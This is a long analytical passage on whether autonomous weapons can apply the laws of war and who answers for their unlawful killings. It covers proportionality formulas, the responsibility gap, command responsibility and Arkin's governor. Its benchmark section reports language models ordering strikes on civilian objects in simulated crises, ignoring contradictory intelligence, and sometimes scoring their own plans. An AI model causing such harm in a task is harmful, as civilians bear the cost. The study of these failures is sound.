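### Interpreting the law and answering for it

The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks better programming would not be enough. He contrasts the laws of war with chess. The rules of chess settle whether a move is legal, which is one reason computers could master the game. The laws of war must be interpreted each time someone applies them, and reasonable interpretations can compete or change as precedents accumulate. Asaro points out that even the ICRC's detailed tests for direct participation in hostilities are called guidelines, not rules.

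Asaro argues from this that proportionality is a duty to deliberate. The lives and objectives a commander must weigh have no fixed values, and the commander partly sets their values by weighing them. Commanders can pass this task to a subordinate, who is also a responsible person and can be asked to justify the decision, but not to a machine, which is not a responsible agent. He therefore wants a person to review each use of lethal force, even if the machine is measurably better than people at applying the rules. He would happily let soldiers use such a machine as an adviser.

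The objection contains two separate claims. The first is that machines cannot interpret law well. Asaro wrote that no known algorithm could consider incompatible perspectives and draw insight from them. This is much less convincing now, because a current language model can set out the prosecution's and the defence's views of an airstrike in a few seconds, although the quality varies. The second claim is that a person must interpret the law and answer for the interpretation, and better machines would not refute that.

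Asaro supports the second claim by comparing war with the courts, where a defendant can question both the rules and how a judge applies them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because soldiers in a convoy get no hearing before a human pilot bombs them, and nobody expects one. Asaro can still reasonably demand that somebody think about their lives, and the lives of any civilians nearby, before the bomb falls.

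The main question is how specifically a person must consider an attack. A commander who approves a kill zone, a certainty threshold and a necessity level has interpreted the law for a whole class of attacks. Asaro would say that this is not enough, because nobody considered the particular people who died. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which clearly means people. But planning happens in advance, and gunners have long shelled map coordinates without seeing who was there. The article therefore supports Asaro's view that the law needs a human interpreter more than it supports the view that this person must examine every target separately.

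Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, takes a middle position. He argues that people should make the decision when humanity and military necessity conflict, but need not be involved in gathering information or in more automatic behaviour, such as close-quarters combat. This would leave people in charge of standards and let machines handle much of the rest. But someone would have to recognise which kind of case had arisen, and close-quarters combat is a poor example of one that needs no judgement, because an enemy is especially likely to drop a weapon and raise their hands there.

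### Setting the values before the mission

Schmitt thinks Human Rights Watch was too quick to rule out machines that can assess proportionality. He points out that armed forces already use a procedure, the collateral damage estimate methodology, to estimate how many civilians an attack will kill or injure. The estimate is based on the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, how likely civilians are to be in nearby buildings, and what the buildings are made of. Schmitt expects that a machine could usually make this estimate about as reliably as people do, because the procedure already depends heavily on scientific algorithms.

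But the estimate determines how senior an officer has to approve an attack, with greater expected harm requiring a higher rank. It does not determine whether the attack is lawful, as Schmitt himself explains. The approving officer then weighs the harm against the military advantage. So this precedent shows that armies can calculate harm, but they use the calculation to choose who makes the judgement.

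Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on the state of the war. In Schmitt's example, an attack on a command centre that would kill five civilians offers a greater advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. In 2013 he thought machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future.

Schmitt's solution is for people to set a limit before the mission, such as the most civilian harm, X, that destroying one tank would generally justify. They would keep X very low and adjust it for the phase of the war and the area. The software could then refine it, for example by raising X if it found a concentration of tanks or a tank heading towards the front. Schmitt accepts that choosing X would be very subjective, but so are commanders' decisions. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty allows commanders a "fairly broad margin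 of judgment" and appeals to their "common sense and good faith".

The reply works best when X is zero. The robot then attacks only if it predicts no civilian harm, so it never has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. This turns the standard into a rule, and a robot could comply with proportionality by following the rule without understanding the standard. Level 1 of the governor's table already works this way. The army would give up many lawful attacks, and the robot would still have to detect civilians, but neither is a problem of legal judgement.

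Any higher value can go out of date. Suppose a commander accepts two civilian deaths for each tank destroyed in the morning, because an enemy brigade is advancing. By afternoon, the brigade has stopped fighting and its officers are negotiating a surrender. Destroying a tank now gains almost nothing, but a robot without a radio link would still apply the morning's limit, which allows 20 civilian deaths for ten tanks. Schmitt's refinement could make this worse, because tanks that have gathered to surrender may look like a concentration. An expiry time on each limit would reduce the danger. It would also be safer to let the software lower X by itself but never raise it.

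### A formula for excessive harm

A more ambitious reply is to model the weighing itself. In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Winter argues that proportionality is fundamentally utilitarian, since it compares what an attack gains with the harm it causes. He proposes starting with the method of Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher who scored pleasures and pains by features such as intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people affected. Lawyers, officers and programmers would then adapt the method to the harms and gains of war. Winter does not try to specify the final algorithm.

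A simple version might permit an attack only if

E(H) ≤ k × E(A)

where E(H) is the expected civilian harm, E(A) is the expected military advantage, and *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a convoy is carrying ammunition, which would make it worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that it is carrying food, which would make it worth 2. Its expected value is 6.8 points. The attack is expected to kill three civilians. If *k* is 0.5, the limit is 3.4 deaths and the attack may go ahead. If *k* is 0.4, the limit is 2.7 and it may not. (All these numbers are invented.)

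A formal model can therefore handle uncertainty about the facts, and probably more consistently than a tired officer. Better intelligence could improve the 60% estimate, but it couldn't settle whether *k* should be 0.4 or 0.5, because that is a disagreement about values. The formula also treats two certain deaths and a 1% chance of 200 deaths as equivalent. A designer who found this unacceptable could add a limit on the worst case, but that would be another value judgement.

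Utilitarianism also fits the law less neatly than Winter suggests. A utilitarian would count the deaths of the soldiers in the convoy as harm and ask whether the war was worth winning. The proportionality rule leaves out the soldiers' deaths and counts military advantage as a gain whichever side gets it, even if that side is the aggressor. The treaty also forbids only excessive harm, whereas Winter describes the rule as requiring the gain to outweigh the harm.

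More practically, he argues that states could use the programming of these weapons to set stricter standards than the law now does. A written *k* has an advantage here because lawyers, allies and journalists could argue about it, whereas a commander may never state what they privately think a life is worth.

Designers could even model the disagreement among commanders by asking 100 experienced officers about a range of attacks and letting the robot fire only where at least 95 would approve. In all other cases, the robot would refer the decision to a person or hold its fire. This may be the closest that software could come to the "reasonable commander", who is also supposed to give definite answers in clear cases. But agreement among officers does not make an attack lawful. If all 100 had got used to heavy civilian losses, a court could find all of them unreasonable.

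### How language models apply the laws of war

Learned systems don't need anyone to write a formula. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, which can include treaties, judgments and military manuals, and the model can then generate an analysis of cases that nobody has encoded. The broader frame problem is much less of an obstacle for such a model, which could easily generate an explanation of why a power line matters to patients on ventilators. This doesn't establish that the model applies the law reliably, which researchers have started to test.

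The most detailed of these tests is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries, places and weapons. The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites, and infrastructure that both civilians and the military use. Each model had to draft a plan of action as a commander. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that the plan respected, and the identification rate is the share that the model mentioned:

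| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused | Constraints identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% | 28.7% |
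| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% | 25.4% |

These results would have surprised the critics of 2012. Still, a model that complies 92% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one violation in ten decisions, if its errors are independent. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models, so today's best systems would probably score higher. The tests included only models, so they do not show how human officers would have done.

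Disproportionate force was the most common violation (38%), followed by attacks on protected sites (27%), indiscriminate attacks on civilians (19%) and the use of restricted weapons (11%). The strongest models mostly made mistakes in subtle cases, such as when they had to weigh several military aims against civilian harm. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected by law.

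The five models that could reason step by step before answering did better when they did so, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.5%. Li and colleagues found that written reasoning made the models more likely to bring up legal limits, for instance by checking whether a target was a protected site.

Three military law experts turned the legal principles, including proportionality, into checklists, which other language models used to score the plans. In a trial on 27 cases, the model judges agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% of the time when they relied on their own legal judgement. The difference is about five cases, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that even learned systems benefit from written rules.

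The compliance scores measure agreement with a checklist that experts wrote, so a model could score well and still break the law if the experts left something out. The scoring panel consisted of GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and some of these models scored their own output.

Hardware is another difficulty for an autonomous weapon. The six larger models ran in data centres. Only the three small ones ran on a laptop, which might fit inside a robot, and they took about 30 seconds for each decision. When Li and colleagues compressed them to run faster, compliance fell sharply, from 31.0% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. A robot could contact a better model by radio, but one of the main arguments for autonomy is that the enemy may jam the radio, and a robot with a working link could ask a person instead. Small models are improving quickly, so the gap between them and larger models may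 not last.

Every model did worse when its information was poor. When 40% of the intelligence in the scenarios was contradictory, Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the rest instead of becoming more cautious. The tactical score does not measure legality, but a commander who ignores conflicting reports is also likely to misjudge the expected harm.

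Older models did worse in a test where each decision affected the next. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports on 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 played the governments of rival countries. All three models chose to attack civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The strikes' average civilian harm value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A limit written into the software would have stayed the same throughout, though a human war cabinet might also accept more harm as a crisis got worse.

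An army would need to test each kind of legal question separately, because results in one area of law may not carry over to another. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, tested language models on human rights law using scenarios that professionals in the field had annotated. Overall accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 57.7%, and accuracy on individual tasks from 2.5% to 77.4%.

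### Combining written rules with learned judgement

The landmark constraint could be compared with the treaties because it is a single line of logic. A military lawyer could read it before a mission, notice that snipers in a church tower would be safe, and decide whether to accept that. The lawyer could also be sure that the rule would work the same way every time, even in cases where it makes no sense.

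A language model can take account of the snipers, the age of the church and the people sheltering inside. But it contains no explicit rule for how many civilian deaths killing a sniper would justify. Its developers can ask it for reasons, though these may not match how it reached its answer. Mostly they have to test it on many cases and hope that those it meets in war are similar. The formal proofs that Dennis and colleagues use for civilian aircraft would be much harder to apply here, because nobody can write down precisely what a correct judgement of proportionality is.

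One compromise is to let a learned model propose attacks and have a governor block those that break a written rule. Of the violations that Li and colleagues found, protected sites and restricted weapons together made up 38%, and written prohibitions would be well suited to these. Disproportionate force made up another 38%, but written prohibitions would be much less useful there because the law sets a standard rather than a rule.

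The learned model could instead be used, like the written rules, only to block attacks. The weapon would fire only if a person had chosen the target, no written rule forbade the attack and the model flagged no serious legal objection. An army would then need to trust the model's judgement much less. If the model blocked a lawful attack, the army would lose a target or some time, and if it failed to block an unlawful one, the person or the written rules could still stop it. But the weapon would no longer be autonomous, because a person would choose its targets.

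## Who answers for an unlawful killing by a machine?

If a person chooses a weapon's targets, investigators know whom to question about an unlawful attack. With an autonomous weapon, several people contribute to a death, but none of them picks the victim. Critics argue that this can leave a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers and users cannot fully predict what the machines will do.

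The objection combines legal liability, moral blame and the victims' right to a remedy, which do not always go together. Someone is liable if a court could convict them or order them to pay, and deserves blame if they acted wrongly, whether or not a court could try them. A remedy is what the victims receive, such as an investigation, an apology or money. A careful driver who hits a child may owe the family compensation without deserving blame, and a general may deserve blame for carelessness but never be tried.

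### Sparrow's argument

The best-known version of the objection is older than the ethical governor. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a drone that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The drone has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It has reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge here. His argument runs as follows:

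1. A side fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. Nor can the commander who sends it.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He thinks we treat enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He also argues, more practically, that prosecutors cannot deter war crimes if they can never identify a culprit. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, so a weapon fails his test only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible.

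Programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and a machine that learns may make choices they could not predict or control. Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for their children's actions once the children have left home.

The commander is a more natural candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire answers for the shells that miss. Sparrow accepts that an officer would also answer for a robot that was merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, so blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous.

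Sparrow argues that a machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us to sympathy. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, calls it incoherent to suppose that a machine genuinely makes decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers answers this well. Children can make decisions that their commander doesn't control, but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

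However, the comparison also weakens his third premise. Sparrow writes that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians, but most people would blame the warlord who gave a ten-year-old a rifle and sent him into a village. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight. The crime was recruiting and using the children at all, so prosecutors did not need to show that Lubanga controlled each shot. States could similarly make it a crime to deploy a weapon that nobody can adequately predict.

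The argument also depends on a kind of autonomy that Arkin's robot doesn't have. The governor applies rules, thresholds and numbers that people gave it, and it has no wish to avoid guarding prisoners. The mistakes it is likely to make are more like stray shells than a soldier's decision to rebel, and Sparrow concedes that the commander could answer for mistakes of that kind.

### What a war crime requires

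Lawyers identify a similar gap with an argument that does not depend on free will. A crime usually requires both an act and a guilty state of mind. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) points out that a robot could perform the act, for example by shooting someone who has surrendered, but could not have the intent. International criminal courts also generally try only human beings.

People who use a robot to kill civilians on purpose are as guilty as they would be with any other weapon, and Human Rights Watch accepts this. Proving their guilt might still be difficult, because the operator and the programmers could blame each other. Cases in which nobody wanted the result are harder. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an armed vessel that patrols for enemy warships by itself and sinks a cruise ship. War crimes require "willful" conduct, which usually means that the accused acted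 intentionally or recklessly. If nobody did, Crootof thinks courts cannot and should not convict anyone.

A prosecutor must show that someone's actions led to the deaths. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the prosecutor must also prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard if the weapon misread its sensors or learned something that nobody expected.

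But these limits also protect people who make mistakes with ordinary weapons. A pilot who honestly and reasonably mistakes a taxi for a military vehicle is not a war criminal, so there is no new gap in accountability if a robot makes the same mistake and no one is convicted. The difference arises when a robot does something that would be deliberate or reckless in a person. A soldier who kept firing at people waving white flags could go to prison, but a robot might do the same because its software does not recognise the flags.

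Crootof also asks who would have been held responsible if an autonomous weapon had shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for helping to deploy the launcher, without establishing who had fired it. Courts can therefore sometimes convict people who deploy a weapon. But the case is a poor precedent for an officer who deployed a robot in good faith, because the judges found that the three men had no right to take part in the fighting. Regular soldiers do have that right, which protects them from murder charges for lawful acts of war.

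### What commanders should have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if subordinates commit crimes, the superior knew or should have known, and the superior failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The superior must also have had effective control over the subordinates. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying this to robots:

| Requirement | Obstacle |
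|---|---|
| A subordinate commits a crime | A robot has no intent, so it commits none |
| The commander knew or should have known | The commander may have had no warning of this kind of failure |
| The commander failed to prevent or punish it | The attack may be too fast to stop, and nobody can punish a robot |
| The commander had effective control | The radio link may have failed |

A soldier who commits a crime can stand trial even if the commander had no warning. Human Rights Watch argues that with robots, nobody would be criminally responsible for anything that happened before a report first warned the commander.

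The first obstacle is serious, but it arises only if the law treats the robot as a subordinate. If the law treats it as a weapon, the commander is the attacker and has a direct duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch correctly replies that a war crimes conviction would still require intent, but a national court martial can punish an officer for neglecting a duty even if the officer had no wish to harm civilians. In 2012 Human Rights Watch accepted that command responsibility would be appropriate for someone who recklessly deployed a robot while aware that it might act unlawfully.

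The second obstacle might be smaller for robots than for people. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would put commanders on notice about only that robot or about every robot with the same software. The second answer seems more reasonable, because identical programs tend to repeat the same error, while one soldier's crime is much weaker evidence about the rest of the platoon. An army that circulated incident reports properly could warn all its commanders within hours.

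Courts disagree about how much a commander must know. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses this in relation to cyber weapons. In the case of Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges rejected a negligence standard and required that information available to the commander at the time gave him notice of the crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter and covers military commanders who "should have known". Even so, a machine that acts in milliseconds may produce no warning before it does harm.

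### Suing the army or the manufacturer

Victims could sue in civil court, which can award money without proof of intent. Human Rights Watch examined the United States because its legal system is unusually favorable to people who sue, and found that the law mostly prevents such suits. The government has immunity for combat, for claims that arise abroad, and for policy choices, which probably include the choice of weapons. American courts dismissed a suit by the heirs of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down.

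Contractors share much of this protection. They are immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a danger the government was unaware of. A separate immunity for harm in combat protected the manufacturer of the Vincennes's air defence system.

Even without these immunities, the victims would have to prove that the product was defective. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills a civilian, because the laws of war permit some civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed. The victims could argue instead that the design was unreasonably dangerous, but they would need costly experts and might find no similar weapon to compare it with.

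Human Rights Watch also considers a no-fault scheme like those that compensate people injured by vaccines. Families would have to prove only the harm, and the government that used the weapon would pay. Human Rights Watch rejects the idea because compensation would not assign blame and would deter little, and it doubts that many governments would agree to such a scheme. Compensation is no substitute for punishment, but a family that has lost its only earner may need the money more than a trial.

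Most of these barriers apply whether or not the weapon is autonomous. A family whose taxi was hit by a missile from a piloted aircraft would face the same immunities, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not give them a right to sue.

### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin's answer is to settle responsibility before the robot leaves. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe how the responsibility advisor, besides explaining the governor's refusals, decides who may start a mission. They admit that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility. The prototype takes the operator through five steps:

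1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator selects a mission from a list that a superior has approved.
3. The screen shows each obligation to use force, in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator accepts the obligations one at a time.
4. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these too.
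5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate them into code, also accept responsibility for their work. Arkin and colleagues want to be able to trace responsibility to everyone who designed, deployed or commanded the robot.

Overrides follow the same principle. If the governor forbids an attack, the screen lists every rule that the attack would break, and the operator must tick each one to override it. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also authorise the override with a code. The system records the override and sends a report to military lawyers and international authorities. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the people who overrode it. A single operator can immediately stop an attack that the governor permits. Arkin and colleagues suggest that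 it may be wiser not to let operators permit forbidden attacks at all.

The design combines the two settings with an "exclusive or", which lets the weapon fire if exactly one of them is true:

| Governor permits the attack | Operator overrides the governor | Weapon can fire |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Read literally, the override reverses whatever the governor has decided, which is dangerous. Suppose an operator uses it to stop a permitted attack. The targets then surrender, and the governor changes its setting to forbid the attack. Because the override is still on, the weapon can now fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software checks what each override was meant to do. A stop command that always took priority would be safer.

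In the team's feasibility test, an experimenter played a new user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. One scenario was based on footage of a helicopter crew told to kill a wounded man. The team did not measure whether the warnings made anyone behave more lawfully and left that question to further experiments.

A record of this kind could be valuable. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that a log of the information considered and the options rejected provides evidence against a commander. But a typed name proves only that someone accepted responsibility, which may still be unfair, as Sparrow complains.

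In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens go further than Arkin and propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robots do. A general could reasonably agree to resign, apologise or lose a pension. But guilt depends on what a person did and knew, so signing an agreement cannot make a volunteer guilty of murder, and a court that punished the volunteer for murder anyway would be punishing a scapegoat.

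### Who knew what about the taxi?

In the governor's convoy scenario, the software classed a nearby taxi as civilian and accepted the risk to it. Suppose instead that a drone is hunting for rocket launchers along a road. It mistakes metal pipes on the roof of a taxi for launch tubes, with a certainty just above the threshold, and kills the driver and three passengers. An investigation finds the following (all the details are invented):

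| When | Who | What they knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| March | Test engineer | Finds that the software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for launchers, but 6% of those with loads on the roof |
| April | Company manager | Knows both figures and puts only the 1% in the manual |
| June | Military lawyer | Reads the manual and approves the weapon for roads with little civilian traffic |
| 6:00 | Commander | Has reports that the road is closed to civilians and authorises the mission until noon |
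| 6:10 | Operator | Accepts the obligations and types their name |
| 9:00 | Intelligence officer | Learns that the road has reopened but forgets to tell the commander |
| 11:40 | Nobody | The drone fires |

Probably none of these people committed a war crime, because nobody intended to kill civilians and the commander's decision was reasonable. *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (Anderson and Waxman, 2017) stresses that the law judges commanders on the information they had at the time.

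The manager is still to blame for hiding a known danger, and the intelligence officer for being careless. The manager's silence would also void the company's immunity, which depends on disclosure, although an American court could still dismiss the case because the deaths happened in combat. The army could discipline the intelligence officer.

The responsibility advisor would identify the operator as responsible, though the operator knew the least and is perhaps the least to blame. None of its five steps shows the operator how often the recognition software is wrong. If the advisor displayed the error rates and the latest report on traffic, and required the commander and the manufacturer to sign for them, its record of who was responsible would be much more accurate.

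Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility among many people. This suits the taxi case well. Sparrow rejects the programmer, the commander and the machine in turn as the one to blame for the whole event, but each person can be responsible for a part of it. However, the parts may be too small to matter. If 20 people each made a minor error, a court might convict none of them, and the family might feel that nobody had answered for four deaths.

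If the commander had received the 9:00 message and let the drone continue, that decision would look reckless. If instead the tests had been thorough and no one could have foreseen the mistake with the pipes, nobody would be to blame. The deaths would be an accident, which Sparrow's first premise allows, provided such accidents are not typical of the weapon.

### Deploying a weapon with a known error rate

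Suppose the manual is accurate and the commander knows that the drone mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for launchers. If two civilian vehicles use the road, the chance that it misidentifies at least one is about 2%. If 200 use it, the chance is 87% if the errors are independent, and the drone will misidentify two on average. In that case, the commander knows that civilians will probably die, but not which ones.

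Such a commander seems to have had control over the harm, since they could have kept the drone on the ground, and without the order the taxi would have reached its destination. Control over a harm does not require control over its details. Someone who throws a brick off a roof into a crowd is responsible for the injury even though they don't choose whom the brick hits.

The commander's criminal guilt is less certain. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness when it convicted Galić for attacks on civilians. In Blaškić's case, the appeals judges said that a person who orders an act must be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will result. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, including awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. Awareness of an 87% chance might meet the first two standards but not the third. It also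 matters whether "the attack" means each strike or the whole mission. There might be good evidence for every strike, even though the mission as a whole was almost certain to kill civilians.

Knowing the error rate could also clear the commander of blame. If soldiers at a roadblock would have mistaken 2% of civilian vehicles for launchers, sending the drone halves the expected number of mistakes. The commander could then tell the family who made the decision and why, which Sparrow says they are owed. They might find the reasons unbearable, but there would be no responsibility gap.

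*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, similarly suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. It adds that this can seem unfair if the machine acts unpredictably. DKI APCSS also regards insufficient predictability as the real ethical problem, rather than the machine's own lack of responsibility. A 1% rate on a test range may be 10% in rain or in a different country. A commander who has no good estimate for local conditions should know that they lack one, and can fairly be held responsible for deploying the drone anyway. This leaves a responsibility gap only where people had good reason to trust their estimate and it was wrong.

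### When the order comes hours before the attack

In the taxi case, 5 hours and 40 minutes pass between the order and the strike. Malik and colleagues warn that this gap lets commanders deny knowing what the system later did. That excuse is weak if the commander could still have called the drone back. The laws of war require an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so the duty to pay attention doesn't end when the drone takes off. If the drone could not receive messages, the commander has to justify the choice to send it without any means of cancelling the attack.

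Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, identifies three situations in which people struggle to stay responsible: when machines act too fast to follow, when they act so slowly that people lose concentration, and when many operate at once. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to decide on future medical treatment. Commanders would first rehearse with the system in a simulation, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, and then specify what it may do. Devitt leaves the legal details open. Rehearsal is a good idea because it would show commanders what kinds of mistakes to expect. But a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body. A commander's directive can establish who is responsible for what happens to others, such as the people in the taxi, but those people never agreed to it.

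Malik and colleagues propose that the government notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for certain offensive operations. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session, which would make it harder to invent a justification after something went wrong. Malik and colleagues compared six such committees, including those of the United States, Britain and India, and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notification today. The laws that give a committee access to secrets often also withhold information about ongoing operations from it.

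### Making the state pay

Anderson and Waxman think the debate puts too much weight on criminal trials. In their view, compliance with the laws of war has traditionally come from pressure on states and armed groups, including sanctions, and from how armies plan operations and write rules of engagement.

States are also much easier to hold responsible than individuals. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and Malik and colleagues point out that this is true no matter who or what carried out the action. Human Rights Watch concedes that one could assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon "relatively easily". It wants individuals to answer as well because punishment deters people, and because blaming a whole nation can provoke revenge and hinder reconciliation. These are good reasons to prosecute individuals, but only if they are guilty.

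Crootof's 2016 proposal is meant for that situation. She wants international law to have "war torts", which would make states pay for serious violations of the laws of war even if no individual acted wilfully. Her model is the domestic law of torts, wrongs for which a victim can claim compensation, much of which developed in response to the machine accidents of the Industrial Revolution. She also makes a case for strict liability, under which the state would pay without proof of fault. Unlike Human Rights Watch, she thinks a successful ban is unlikely and might even be harmful.

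The taxi case shows a weakness in the 2016 proposal. If everyone took proper precautions and the mistake was reasonable, the state could argue that it had broken no law. In a second article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) recognises that this problem is much older than autonomous weapons. International law makes nobody liable for civilian harm that is lawful and unintended, however terrible. Her broader proposal would require states to pay for lawful harm too.

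The Vincennes case shows that a state can get compensation for victims' families when it chooses to. Nobody stood trial for shooting down the airliner, and the families' own lawsuits failed. But Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the passengers' deaths, without accepting legal liability. The families needed a government willing to press their claim for years. The relatives of a taxi driver killed by a drone in rebel-held territory may have no such government, and the army that killed him would hold the drone's records.

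## Would robots that obey the law make wars easier to start?

Even if an army's robots never attacked the wrong person and never caused excessive civilian harm, its government could still send them to conquer a neighbour, and the ethical governor would not prevent it. Several critics of autonomous weapons fear that such robots would make wars more common, because a government that sends machines risks fewer of its own people.

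### Starting a war and fighting one

The laws of war (*jus in bello*) limit how each side fights, and they bind the aggressor and the defender equally. A separate body of law (*jus ad bellum*) limits when a state may resort to force. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may generally use force against another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, lists six conditions for starting a just war: just cause, right intent, legitimate authority, last resort, probability of success, and proportionality. Proportionality here applies to the whole war, so a government has to weigh all the harm it expects against the good it hopes to achieve. A war could fail this test even if every attack in it were lawful.

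Arkin's governor checks only individual attacks. It requires people to have authorised lethal force, but it has no way to check whether they were right to do so. In the convoy scenario, the drone would have dropped the same bomb whether it belonged to an invading army or to the country under attack. A rule against aggression wouldn't help much, because the government that started the war would also supply the facts the robot used to apply the rule.

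### Why the threshold might fall

A government's threshold for war is how much it must expect to gain before it will accept the losses from using force. In a democracy, soldiers' deaths are among the greatest of these losses. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey argues that fear of casualties has held back American military action since the Vietnam War. He refers to the "Dover test", which concerns how much the number of dead soldiers hurts a government at the next election and is named after the Delaware air base that receives their coffins. If robots do the fighting, Sharkey expects citizens to care much less about wars abroad, except for the expense.

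Human Rights Watch worries that leaders who no longer fear for their own troops might discount or ignore the danger to enemy civilians. It cites Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare, who thinks drones have already lowered the threshold for going to war. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make force seem low-risk. That impression could be mistaken because, as Sharkey notes, an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at may turn to terrorist attacks on civilians in the country that sent the robots.

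*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) relates the worry to a standard theory of bargaining. War destroys lives and resources, so there is usually some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. The greater these losses, the wider the range of such settlements.

For example, suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points. The stronger state thinks it has a 65% chance of winning a war, but the weaker state puts the stronger state's chance at 50%. If each would lose 10 points by fighting, the stronger state expects to end up with 55 points from a war and the weaker state expects to end up with 40. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gives the stronger state between 55 and 60 points to a war.

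Suppose that robots cut the stronger state's costs to 2 points. It now expects to gain 63 points by fighting, but the weaker state will still concede only 60, so no deal is possible. The deal fails even though neither state has become greedier or more overconfident, because the high cost of war had been offsetting their disagreement about who would win. If both had put the stronger state's chance of winning at 65%, they could still have made a deal, though on worse terms for the weaker state.

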